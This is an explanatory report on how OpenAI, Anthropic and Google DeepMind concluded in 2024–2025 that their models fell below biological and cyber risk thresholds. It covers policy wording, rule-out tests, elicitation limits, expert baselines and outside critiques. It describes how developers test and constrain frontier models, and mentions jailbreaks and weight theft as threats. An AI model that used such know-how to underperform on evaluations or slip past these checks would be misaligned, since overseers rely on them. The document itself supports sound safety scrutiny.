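# How AI developers judged models to be just below biological and cyber risk thresholds, 2024–2025

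## What did a developer have to show to call a model below a threshold?

In a frontier safety policy, an AI company promises to test its most capable models for severe dangers and to add safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of capability. METR, a non-profit AI safety organisation, introduced the concept in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the first company policy appeared in September 2023, sixteen companies agreed to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025. In most of these policies, the company names a capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, that would make a model too dangerous to release with ordinary protections, and it tests whether its models are getting close. If one is, the company restricts what users can get out of it and guards its weights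 more tightly. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copied them could run the model with its safeguards removed. Nine of the twelve companies also set conditions under which they would hold back a release.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all had such policies before 2025. Between September 2024 and mid-2025, they released a series of models with rising scores on biological and cyber tests, and repeatedly concluded that the newest model still lacked the capability at which their policies required stronger safeguards. The developer normally publishes this conclusion, called a below-threshold verdict, in a system card (or model card), a report that accompanies the model and describes its safety tests and results. The same company wrote the threshold, chose the tests, ran or commissioned them, and gave the verdict.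 The value of the verdict depended on how the company had worded the threshold and what it accepted as proof.

### Where the thresholds lay

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It graded each as Low, Medium, High or Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective October 2024) graded safeguards instead of models. All of Anthropic's models at the time were subject to AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) protections, and a model that reached a "Capability Threshold" needed the stronger ASL-3 protections.

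Google DeepMind used Critical Capability Levels, each the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, was current until 4 February 2025, when the company replaced it with version 2.0. All three companies have since rewritten their policies, and Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

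The important biological threshold concerned models that could help people with little training. OpenAI rated a model Medium if it helped existing experts create a known threat, and High if it "enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field", such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create one. OpenAI reasoned that helping experts adds only limited risk because they already know a good deal, while helping beginners greatly increases the number of people who could do harm. It also rated a model High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat. Anthropic set its CBRN threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Google DeepMind began with separate levels for amateurs and experts, then merged them in version 2.0 of its framework into CBRN uplift 1, which covered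 a model that could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and so substantially raise that actor's ability to cause mass casualties.

These definitions contain no numbers, and words like "significantly" leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies them. Anthropic acknowledged that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", and kept a confidential list of the particular capabilities that would worry it. Its policy also words the threshold in two slightly different ways. The summary refers to helping people create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them, while the appendix refers to helping them obtain, produce *or* deploy them. A model that could help only with production would meet the second wording but arguably not the first.

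A developer also had to choose what to compare the model with. Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with other tools, so it cannot be measured until those tools are specified. Anthropic chose the online resources available in 2023, and assumed an attacker with funding, up to a year to work and no specialist knowledge at the start. For its CBRN level, Google DeepMind chose a baseline in which the attacker used no generative AI. A fixed baseline matters because, without one, a developer could compare each model only with its predecessor and find a small improvement every time, however large the total improvement.

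The cyber thresholds differed more from company to company. At OpenAI's Medium level, a model made skilled attackers much more productive, for instance by more than halving the time they needed for key tasks. At High, a model equipped with tools could develop "high-value exploits against hardened targets without human intervention", or could carry out a whole operation alone if given a detailed strategy. An exploit turns a software flaw into an attack, and a hardened target is a well-defended system. OpenAI's example of a high-value exploit was one that breaks into an iPhone without any action by its owner. A model could therefore improve a great deal after reaching Medium and still fall short of High.

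Google DeepMind at first defined one cyber level as fully automating opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, and another as enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks. Version 2.0 redefined both in terms of cost. "Cyber autonomy level 1" now meant drastically cutting the cost of complete attacks on weakly defended organisations. "Cyber uplift level 1" meant helping enough with high-impact attacks to cut the resources they needed by "an order of magnitude or more" compared with the AI tools of 2024. A critic could in principle check this figure, like OpenAI's factor of two at Medium, but the cost of a hypothetical attack on a national power grid is hard to measure.

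Anthropic's policy had no formal ASL-3 threshold for cyber. It listed cyber operations as a capability under "ongoing assessment", and Anthropic promised to consult experts, run tests before or after release and document any salient results. ASL-3 protections might turn out to be appropriate, according to the policy, but they also might not, since defenders could use the same capabilities. Four months later, in the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic was still "uncertain about whether such risk crosses the catastrophic threshold". The cyber scores it reported in early 2025 therefore could not be compared with a formal threshold.

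### Who decided, and what a crossing would have cost

At OpenAI, a Preparedness team ran the tests and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appointed. The group assessed the evidence and recommended a course of action. The chief executive or a designee made the decision, which the board of directors could reverse. OpenAI said leadership could also decide without the group, which could not block a decision by delaying it. The system card for o3-mini (OpenAI, 2025) described "indicator" tests, each with a result that pointed towards a risk level. When a model met or seemed to be approaching an indicator threshold, the advisory group analysed the data further before determining whether the model had reached that risk level.

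None of the three policies gave an outsider a veto. Anthropic gave the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. They worked from a Capability Report that set out the case for the verdict. Before releasing a model, they had to send their decision, the report and any feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults. Google DeepMind was vaguer, saying that "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as its AGI Safety Council, would review and approve the response when a model set off a warning.

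A High rating at OpenAI would have blocked a model's release until refusals, restricted access or other safeguards brought the rating down to Medium. The company rated each model before and after safeguards, and could release it only if the second rating was Medium or lower. OpenAI also had to harden its security by the time a model reached High, which might mean limiting access to a named list of staff. Neither requirement applied at Medium. The company described pausing deployment or development as a last resort.

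Anthropic set out its requirements in more detail. Under ASL-2, it needed security that would probably stop most opportunistic attackers. Under ASL-3, it had to protect the model's weights against criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, which it expected to take roughly 5–10% of its employees. For deployment, it had to have its own testers attack the safeguards and show that realistic adversaries were highly unlikely to extract dangerous help consistently. It also had to show that it could find and fix breaches quickly. If the safeguards were not ready, the company could use interim measures, such as blocking some answers or sending dangerous topics to a weaker model. Failing that, it would withdraw the model. It would also pause the training of any model of comparable or greater ability until the ASL-3 security was in place.

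Google DeepMind required a safety case before general release of a model at a Critical Capability Level, meaning a structured, assessable argument that the developer had reduced the risk to an appropriate level. For the biological and cyber levels it recommended modest security, the second level on a scale by the research organisation RAND, partly because it thought attackers with few resources were unlikely to steal model weights. In 2024 the company wrote that if a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready, it "would" put further deployment or development on hold, or add protocols such as more precise tests. In February 2025 it wrote that its response "may" involve a hold, and that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

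At all three companies, a model that crossed a threshold could still be released, but it needed safeguards. The work this required depended on how many of them the company had already built. A developer with its safeguards ready could err on the side of caution with little consequence, while one without them would have to delay its product. The people who judged whether a model had crossed the threshold were also the ones who would have to delay it. This is a good reason to look closely at the standard of proof, though it is not evidence that any particular verdict was wrong.

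### Ruling a capability out

The three policies differ on this question. To keep a model at ASL-2, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold even with foreseeable improvements. If Anthropic could not show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It had to map the plausible routes to harm, give strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills, demonstrate that researchers with an attacker's realistic resources could not elicit those skills, and informally forecast how far scores would rise before the next round of testing. A footnote added that if a model was "just barely below" the line, the officer could limit further training until ASL-3 measures were ready. Another said there might be a substantial period in which Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards because it could not rule the risk out, even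 though models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

OpenAI's framework has no such default. Its advisory group asked whether a model had reached a level, and the text leaves unclear what happens if the evidence is inconclusive.

Google DeepMind relied on a margin of safety. It ran "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold set low enough for a model to cross it before reaching the Critical Capability Level. In the first version of its framework, the company wanted to be confident that a model would trigger the alert while still a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of further tuning, away from the level. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power.) Version 2.0 kept the margin but removed the figures. An alert required the company to assess how close the model was to the level and draw up a response, but did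 not by itself mean that the model had reached it.

All of this depends on one kind of evidence, a model's failure on a rule-out test, which is easier than the real task. Developers use these tests because it would be unethical to let a novice try to make a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. They reason that anyone able to do the real task could also pass the easier test, so a model that fails the test cannot do the real task.

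To argue from a failed test that a model is below a threshold, a developer must show that the test is clearly easier than the real task and that the model clearly failed it. If the test consists of intricate DNA puzzles that a weapon-maker would never have to solve, a model might fail every puzzle and still be of great help to that weapon-maker. If the test is suitable but the model scores about as well as professional scientists, the model hasn't clearly failed, and the result leaves open whether it could do the real task.

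A high score on a rule-out test does not prove that a model is dangerous, as developers often and correctly pointed out. Discussing its tests of AI research ability, Anthropic cautioned that high performance was not necessarily direct evidence of the capability it worried about. It said much the same of biology, where success may also depend on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down and usually learn by doing. But a high score does remove one piece of evidence that the model is below the threshold. The developer then has to find a harder test, produce other evidence, or stop claiming to have ruled the capability out. A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer rule anything out. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic declared one public set of biology questions saturated and stopped counting it as a valid rule-out.

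Some tests define a range of inconclusive scores. For a set of long virology tasks, Anthropic decided that a score below 50% would rule ASL-3 out, a score above 80% would rule it in, and anything between would require further evaluation. A single result in the middle did not trigger ASL-3, because the policy required Anthropic to judge the evidence as a whole. But under Anthropic's own rule, enough results in that range would have favoured the stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have responded to the same results with more analysis.

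### Making the failure believable

A model can fail a test for reasons other than lack of ability, such as refusing to answer. Developers therefore test helpful-only models, versions trained not to refuse, which OpenAI called "pre-mitigation" models. The policies also treat theft of the weights and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) as real possibilities, and refusals offer little protection against either.

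A model may also fail a test because the testers did not get the best out of it. Their effort to do so, through better prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts, is called elicitation. It is never complete, so OpenAI told readers to treat all its results as a lower bound on what a model could do, and wrote that additional elicitation "could substantially increase observed performance". This makes it harder to rely on low scores to judge a model below a threshold. An underestimate does no harm if the gap between the model and the threshold is wide, but it may account for the whole gap if the gap is narrow.

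Whether a score counts as low depends on what it is compared with, usually an expert baseline, which is the score of human specialists on the same test. These baselines are less definite than they sound, because they depend on how the experts' results are combined. For a test on repairing faulty laboratory protocols, OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus score was 54%. A developer whose model scored 50% could truthfully report that it scored above the median expert or that it scored below the expert consensus.

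Uplift trials come closer to measuring what the thresholds describe than question-and-answer tests, which measure only what a model knows. The organisers give two groups of people the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. In trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with no laboratory work. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had the model with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans. Anthropic called such written trials substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios, in which an attacker also needs materials, equipment, persistence and practical skill.

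The standard cybersecurity exercise is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and recover a hidden string of text, the "flag". Success is easy to verify, and challenges range from high-school to professional competitions. A cyber range is a larger exercise in which the model attempts an attack from start to finish on a simulated network of machines.

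Cyber scores come with a further complication, the number of tries. Developers often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all k of them is (1−p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k.

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts, the number OpenAI gave o3-mini, is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. This formula applies to a single task, not to an average over many. If a model solves half the tasks in a set 20% of the time and the other half never, its average per attempt is also 10%, but its pass@12 for the set is only about 47%, because retries don't help with the tasks it never solves.

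So 10% and 72% can both be valid scores for the same model on the same challenge, and which is more relevant depends on the type of attack. The higher score is more realistic when an attacker can practise on a private copy of the target and a failed attempt has few consequences. Anthropic made this point about attacks on web applications, where even moderate success rates could be of real help. It was more doubtful about attacks on whole networks, since a novice who needs the model to do everything may gain little from a success that comes once in 30 tries.

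## How did OpenAI argue that its models could help experts but not novices with biological weapons?

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first "reasoning" model, a kind that works through many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low for CBRN risk a month earlier, but it rated o1-preview Medium after finding that the model was significantly more useful than a search engine to trained experts planning an attack. By April 2025, the company had also released o1, o3-mini, deep research, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini. It judged the biological risk of all of them to be below High, but its stated reasons changed over those seven months.

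OpenAI gave its original reasons in a few lines of the o1-preview system card, quoted in Sherwood News' *But how risky are OpenAI's new models, really?* It said the model could help experts with "the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat", but considered this a limited risk, as in its policy. It also said the model did not enable non-experts to create a biological threat, because that takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

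This argument divides making a weapon into planning and laboratory work. An expert can already do the laboratory work, so help with planning is useful. A novice with the same plan would get stuck in the laboratory, where procedures fail for reasons nobody has written down. If that is right, a model that is good only at planning mostly helps experts, who need little help.

The weak point in OpenAI's argument is the claim that a model cannot make up for missing laboratory skill. A beginner can tell a model what went wrong, get a likely explanation and try again, much as they could with a supervisor over the phone. A model that reliably gave good advice of this kind would replace at least some of the skill, even though it can't handle equipment. So OpenAI needed evidence that o1-preview gave poor advice on laboratory problems.

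The argument also did not cover the other criterion for a High rating, enabling an expert to develop a novel threat. Experts have the laboratory skills that novices lack, so this criterion needed separate evidence.

### Three stand-ins for laboratory work

The most direct evidence would be an uplift trial in a real laboratory. In July 2024, OpenAI announced a study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, in which experts and novices would use GPT-4o while carrying out safe, standard procedures. But OpenAI released o1-preview before completing any such study, and published no interim results. Much later, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reported a pilot with Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a laboratory. For o1-preview, OpenAI cited three multiple-choice tests, which it described as an early indicator of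 success at key laboratory tasks.

Luca Righetti analysed the three tests in October 2024. He then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which had funded two of them, but he was writing in a personal capacity. For each test, he asked whether it was clearly easier than the real task of helping a novice in a laboratory, and whether o1-preview had clearly failed it. Both questions apply to any test meant to rule out a capability.

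ProtocolQA is a multiple-choice test on correcting ordinary molecular biology procedures that contain deliberate errors or gaps. Righetti thought it was easy enough that a clear failure would have been solid evidence for OpenAI's position, but o1-preview did not clearly fail. A near-final version scored 74.5%, and the final version scored 81%. Human experts with access to Google had scored about 79% in the test creators' own trial. OpenAI left this comparison out of its system card.

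OpenAI had developed the tacit knowledge test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The test's questions concern details that are obscure to anyone outside the field, and answering them may require tracking down the researchers who wrote a paper. The near-final o1-preview scored 69%, against 67% for GPT-4o. OpenAI gave no expert score, so readers couldn't tell whether 69% was a failure. Righetti added that difficult multiple-choice tests often contain mistakes. In GPQA, a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, only 74% had an uncontroversially correct answer. If Gryphon's test had similar flaws, 69% might be as good as an expert could do.

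The one clear gap was on Cloning Scenarios, a set of puzzles about joining and copying pieces of DNA. The near-final o1-preview scored 39%, about halfway between random guessing (20%) and the experts (60%). But this test doesn't meet the other condition, because it isn't clearly easier than the real task. Its creators designed it to test whether models could help professional biologists with new research, and experts need specialised software and up to an hour for each question. Some biological threats also involve no cloning of this kind, so a model could fail these puzzles and still be a capable coach.

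The 21-point gap with the experts is also a rough measurement, although it is probably real. Righetti noticed that four of the five models in OpenAI's chart had the same score, 39.4%, and suspected an error. Another possible explanation is that the test is very short. The public version has 33 questions, and 13 correct answers out of 33 is 39.4%. If OpenAI used that version, each question was worth three percentage points and the standard error of the score was about 8.5 points.

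Righetti also objected that all three tests measured a model working alone, whereas the threshold concerned a person working with a model. In an earlier OpenAI test with long written answers, novices scored 20–30% using only the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o's help. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4o scored about 0% by itself on what seemed to be the same test. Righetti acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the marking in between. If neither changed, a model's own score is a poor measure of how much it can help, because people can break a problem into parts, check the answers and ask again.

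Righetti concluded that he could not tell from these tests whether o1-preview met the definition of High, and doubted that OpenAI could. He was criticizing the evidence for the verdict, which does not imply that the verdict was wrong. Nobody had shown that a novice with o1-preview could make anything dangerous. Righetti had pointed out in an earlier essay, *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, that passing the tests wouldn't have shown this either. He gave OpenAI credit for publishing enough detail for an outsider to check its reasoning, which other companies mostly did not.

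The US and UK AI safety institutes tested the full version of o1 before its release in December 2024. Their report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) included the American results on biology but withheld the British ones. The US institute gave o1 software for handling DNA sequences and tested it on Cloning Scenarios. On average, o1 scored below the human experts, but it matched them when the institute asked each question 20 times and took o1's most common answer.

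Taking the most common answer from 20 attempts is more realistic than counting a question as solved if any attempt is right, because a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which attempt is correct but can see which answer comes up most. So by December a simple technique had closed the only clear gap in the September evidence, although for o1 and not for o1-preview.

Other results from the US institute were more favourable to OpenAI's position. It found that o1 was weaker than human experts on ProtocolQA, where o1-preview had seemed to match them. The difference in scoring may explain part of this. When human experts declined to answer a question, the institute credited them with the score they would have got by guessing, which raised the human baseline. The institute said it was uncertain how o1's abilities would translate into real-world risk. It recommended giving people practical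 tasks in a laboratory, since multiple-choice tests reveal little once a model reaches the level of experts.

### Harder tests and expert scores

When OpenAI released o3-mini at the end of January 2025, its card listed ten biological tests, compared with three stand-ins for laboratory work in September. Several of the ten included scores from human experts. The rating was still Medium, and OpenAI repeated its earlier sentence about laboratory skills but added the word "yet", saying that creating a threat took skills that the models "cannot *yet* replace".

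The most important addition was an open-ended version of ProtocolQA. OpenAI took 108 of the multiple-choice questions and removed the options, so the model had to find the error and explain how to fix it. The released version of o3-mini scored 23%, and the helpful-only version scored 18%. Both were far below the median expert (42%) and the expert consensus (54%).

This was better evidence than anything OpenAI had published for o1-preview, because an open-ended question is closer to what a coach has to do. A novice with a failed experiment doesn't get a list of possible explanations that includes the right one. Scores also fell sharply in the new format. OpenAI described o3-mini's 23% as similar to the score of o1-preview, which had scored 81% when given the options. Experts' scores fell much less, from about 79% to a median of 42%, although these were different groups of experts working under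 different conditions. This suggests that the models had relied more than the humans on eliminating wrong options.

The US institute had seen something similar when it made some of its DNA questions open-ended. The scores of o1 and most other models fell, but many of the o1 answers marked wrong were off by just one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379, so part of the drop came from strict marking. Strict marking may also have lowered the scores on OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA, where a partly correct suggestion could still be useful to someone in a laboratory.

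Chance in the selection of questions can't explain the gap. OpenAI warned that its published confidence intervals mostly ignore this kind of error, but a reader can estimate it. For a score of 23% on 108 questions, the standard error is

√(0.23 × 0.77 / 108) ≈ 0.04,

or about four percentage points, and o3-mini was 19 points below the median expert. The median is itself uncertain, since it comes from only 19 people, but the gap is wide enough to count as a clear failure.

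The tacit knowledge test now had expert scores too, but these supported OpenAI's argument less. The 80th percentile score among scientists with doctorates was 63%, and the helpful-only o3-mini scored 68%. No model had reached the expert consensus score of 80%. The expert scores also provide an answer to Righetti's question about o1-preview, because its 69% in September was higher than most individual experts would have scored.

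Whether 68% counts as a failure depends on which expert score it should be compared with. A consensus combines the knowledge of several people, so a model can fall short of it and still know more than almost any single expert. The threshold concerned someone who had taken perhaps one introductory course, and who would learn a lot from an adviser that outperformed four out of five scientists with doctorates. A score between 63% and 80% is therefore weak evidence that a model could not usefully help novices.

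On most of the other tests, o3-mini did at least as well as the human comparison:

- OpenAI asked long-form questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. It wrote that the test was "reaching a point of saturation", because the helpful-only models seemed able to bring together the relevant information quite well.
- For some of these questions, 46 biologists compared models' answers with answers by human experts. OpenAI had drawn the human answers from the three best that experts with internet access had given. The biologists still preferred those of the helpful-only o3-mini for accuracy, for clarity and for how easily someone could carry them out in a laboratory.
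- On 350 multiple-choice questions about problems in virology experiments, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, o3-mini scored 53% and o1 scored 59%. The average human score was 40%, and even GPT-4o was slightly above it.
- On BioLP-bench, another test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, o3-mini equalled the expert score of 38%. That score came from graduate students, because the test's developer couldn't afford more senior scientists.

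The biologists' preference for o3-mini's answers is a particular problem for OpenAI's argument about novices, because they were judging how easy each procedure would be to carry out, which is where a beginner needs the most help. But nobody tried the procedures, and clear instructions can still contain errors that show up only in a laboratory.

Two of the remaining exercises had little bearing on novices. In one, seven biologists used o3-mini for a week while answering long-form questions. All of them found it significantly more useful than the internet alone, although its answers sometimes included fabricated information. This supports the Medium rating, which concerned help for experts. OpenAI also tested whether models could do a laboratory assistant's computer work, such as ordering DNA online. Scores ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the task and the software around the model. OpenAI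 concluded that models could not yet fully automate such work, though a novice who can place an order unaided doesn't need a model to do it.

That leaves open-ended ProtocolQA as the one test of laboratory troubleshooting that o3-mini clearly failed. This failure is reasonable grounds to doubt that o3-mini could coach a novice, but the verdict now depended heavily on it. On BioLP-bench, which is meant to measure much the same skill, o3-mini matched the human experts. BioLP-bench's developer had already pointed out that one model could score twice as high as another on BioLP-bench even when their ProtocolQA scores were similar, and that nobody knew why.

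OpenAI's caution that its results were lower bounds applies to ProtocolQA too. The system card listed several ways a model might do better outside the tests, including further training, longer attempts and new ways of interacting with it. It also noted that people who used a model repeatedly over weeks or months might be affected in ways that OpenAI's tests with human participants had missed. This matters for the argument about novices because someone learning laboratory work would use a model repeatedly, and a single answer to a question can't show how far a beginner would get after many rounds of failure and advice.

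For nuclear and radiological weapons, OpenAI used a method tied more directly to its thresholds. Ten specialists held 123 conversations with the helpful-only o3-mini and rated each conversation Low, Medium, High or Critical. They initially rated eight High, but further expert reviews lowered all eight ratings. The card contained no such ratings for biology. It listed a similar exercise, in which experts would look for help with designing novel chemical or biological weapons, but gave no result. Helping experts design novel weapons was the part of the High definition that the laboratory-skills argument didn't cover.

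### From "cannot yet replace" to "on the cusp"

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated less than four weeks later on 25 February, covered a product that uses an early version of o3 to search the internet and write long reports. OpenAI again rated the model Medium and wrote that it could help experts plan. But it replaced the sentence about laboratory skills with a statement that several of its biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". It expected them to cross the High threshold "in the near future", and said it was investing more in safeguards and harder tests.

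The two statements are compatible, since a model can be close to a threshold without having crossed it, but they give different reasons for thinking that novices were not yet getting dangerous help. In January, OpenAI pointed to the need for practical skill, which a chatbot could not supply. In February, it said only that the model had not yet crossed the threshold, though it was close. It also urged others to prepare for a world in which "informational barriers" to making such weapons were much lower, for instance by improving the physical security of materials.

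OpenAI's wording had changed much more than its published scores. On open-ended ProtocolQA, deep research scored 28% with internet access and 27% without it, four or five points above o3-mini but 14 points below the median expert. On tacit knowledge, it scored 72% with internet access and 68% without it, and the lower score was no better than o3-mini's. On SecureBio's virology questions, a helpful-only version with internet access scored 62%, three points above o1's earlier result. OpenAI didn't say which of its tests put the models on the cusp. It may have had evidence that it left out of the card, or it may have taken more seriously results that had been high for months.

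OpenAI's one new piece of evidence about novices came from a group of outside experts, who had seen its test results and had limited use of the model. They thought the average novice "would not be fully enabled" by deep research to create a biological threat. This was the closest any of these cards came to a direct judgment on the threshold, but a model could give a novice a great deal of help without fully enabling them. The policy's definition of High concerned people with basic training, who may be more capable than an average novice. The experts also relied partly on tests that OpenAI had chosen, so their opinion was not an independent check on those tests.

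The card also covered experts developing novel threats. Specialists from the contractor Signature Science tried to get new weapon designs from the helpful-only model. They found it meaningfully better than o1 at connecting knowledge from different sources, but it could not produce an answer that was both novel and technically feasible. None of the 31 scenarios they examined reached High. The laboratory-skills argument had never addressed novel threats from experts, and here OpenAI based its reasoning on the model's performance.

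OpenAI published the *GPT-4.5 System Card* two days later. GPT-4.5 was a large model without the step-by-step reasoning of the o-series, and OpenAI also rated it Medium. The card omitted the sentence about laboratory skills and the warning about being on the cusp, and it did not separately explain why novices could not benefit. GPT-4.5 scored lower than deep research on most of the biological tests. It scored 18% on open-ended ProtocolQA, six points below o1, and 29% on BioLP-bench, below the expert score. On tacit knowledge, however, it equalled deep research at 72%. The Medium rating therefore covered models with quite different results, including one that OpenAI placed near the upper limit.

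### Fewer tests for a stronger model

OpenAI (2025) repeated the "on the cusp" passage almost word for word in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, published on 16 April 2025. These were its first models released under a new version of the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI stated that neither reached High, rather than assigning a Medium rating. The main results it had published since September compare as follows.

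| Model | OpenAI's wording on novices | Open-ended ProtocolQA (experts: median 42%, consensus 54%) | Tacit knowledge (experts: 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Needs laboratory skills that models "cannot replace" | Not reported at release | 69% |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | Needs laboratory skills that models "cannot yet replace" | 18–23% | 68% (helpful-only) |
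| Deep research, February 2025 | "On the cusp" of meaningful help | 27–28% | 68–72% |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | No statement | 18% | 72% |
| o3, April 2025 | "On the cusp" of meaningful help | Best version between 42% and 54% | Between 63% and 80% |

The o3 card reported results from only four biological tests: the long-form questions, SecureBio's virology questions, open-ended ProtocolQA and tacit knowledge. OpenAI no longer reported BioLP-bench or the biologists' comparison of answers, on which earlier models had already matched or beaten human experts. It also left out the search for novel weapon designs, on which deep research had fallen short. OpenAI therefore does not seem to have selected the most reassuring results. But readers had less evidence about a more capable model, at a time when OpenAI was saying that the threshold was close.

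The long-form test was again "reaching saturation"; the helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini scored above 20% at every stage. On the virology questions, both models beat the average human score, as GPT-4o had. On tacit knowledge, both scored above the 80th percentile of experts but below the expert consensus. None of these results could rule out useful help to a novice, for the same reasons as in January.

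The important change was on open-ended ProtocolQA, the test that had given OpenAI its best evidence. Every version of the new models still scored below the median expert except a helpful-only o3 with internet access, which scored above the median but below the consensus. This version is the most relevant for judging what a determined attacker could do, because it also has the tools a real user would have. Some of its advantage may not be real, because ProtocolQA is a published test and OpenAI warned that a model could have benefited from online discussion of it. In February, though, internet access had raised deep research's score on the test by only one point, which OpenAI took as a sign that such contamination had little effect.

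If the o3 result is roughly right, the clear failure that supported the January verdict was gone by April. The only expert scores o3 had not reached were the two consensus figures. OpenAI didn't argue that the consensus is the proper standard, though a developer could make a serious case for it, perhaps on the grounds that a novice can't spot an adviser's mistakes and therefore needs an exceptionally reliable adviser.

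OpenAI may have based its verdict on more evidence than it published. It had given the American and British institutes early access to test the biological abilities of o3 and o4-mini, but their findings are not in the system card. OpenAI's policy did not require a formal report on safeguards for models below High, but the company said it had put significant protections in place anyway. The dispute is therefore more about whether the published tests justified the verdict than about whether OpenAI had released an unprotected model.

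### No stated result that would change the verdict

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, criticized OpenAI in 2025 for not explaining how it concluded from four sets of published results that o3 was not High. He said OpenAI hadn't explained how a test score translated into uplift for a novice, or what score would have changed its conclusion. He thought the results seemed to suggest that o3 did have dangerous biological capabilities, and certainly didn't rule them out.

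He went too far in writing that, apart from the saturated long-form test, OpenAI's models matched or substantially outperformed the human experts. They did match or exceed the average human score in virology and the 80th percentile on tacit knowledge. On open-ended ProtocolQA, only one version of o3 did so, and only against the median. No model had reached either consensus score. High scores on written tests are also weak evidence of danger, as Righetti had argued.

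His point about the missing explanation is harder to answer. OpenAI had a system of "indicator" results that corresponded to risk levels, so it presumably had some idea of what a High result in biology would look like, but it did not publish a description of one. Anthropic had published cut-off scores for its long virology tasks. Such numbers are open to dispute, but they let a reader see whether a result suggests higher or lower risk. Without them, a reader of the o3 card can't tell whether outscoring the median expert on ProtocolQA brought the model closer to High, or whether even beating the consensus score would have made any difference.

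OpenAI could have explained which results mattered most while still weighing all the evidence, as its Safety Advisory Group was supposed to do. It could reasonably object to letting a single score decide the matter, since a fixed number on a flawed test might trigger a High rating for a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. In September and January, OpenAI had given a reason that outsiders could examine, which was that novices lack laboratory skills and models can't supply them. By April it had dropped that reason and offered no other, although nobody had yet published a laboratory trial showing whether it was true.

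OpenAI described its tests as lower bounds on ability, which weakens its argument further. o3's scores already placed it on the cusp of the threshold, so if its true ability was higher, it might have been over the threshold when OpenAI released it. OpenAI reported no margin of safety for biology and forecast that its models would soon cross the threshold. Three months after releasing o3, it chose to treat ChatGPT agent as High, and it did the same for gpt-5-thinking in its *GPT-5 System Card*.

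## Why did OpenAI's cybersecurity verdicts stay below High as scores rose from o1 to o3?

OpenAI's models started with much lower scores in cybersecurity than in biology, but improved much faster. In 2024, GPT-4o solved almost none of the university-level or professional hacking challenges that OpenAI gave it. By April 2025, o3 could solve more than half of the professional ones within 12 attempts. Over that period, OpenAI's verdict rose only once, from Low to Medium. At first, the company could point to low scores. As the scores rose, it relied more on the difference between a hacking challenge and a real attack, and it built simulated networks to test its models under more realistic conditions.

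### The scores and the verdicts

The challenges were capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs) from public competitions, with more than 100 in each test. Some involved breaking into a web application, others defeating encryption or finding a flaw in a running program. The model could run commands on a computer with common hacking tools. One of OpenAI's security experts sorted the challenges into three levels by the skill a human would need to solve them. In the 2025 tests, challenges at the upper two levels required linking at least two steps and could not be solved by copying a textbook example.

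| Model | Attempts per challenge | High school | Collegiate | Professional | Verdict on cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 10 | 19% | 0% | 1% | Low |
| o1, December 2024 | – | – | About 20% (estimate) | – | Low |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | 12 | 61% | 21% | 21% | Low |
| Deep research without internet access, February 2025 | 12 | 82% | 55% | 47% | Medium |
| Deep research with internet access, February 2025 | 12 | 92% | 91% | 70% | Medium |
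| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 12 | 53% | 16% | 2% | Low |
| o4-mini, April 2025 | 12 | 80% | 55% | 41% | Not High |
| o3, April 2025 | 12 | 89% | 68% | 59% | Not High |

The last two verdicts have a different form because OpenAI had just abolished its Low and Medium ratings.

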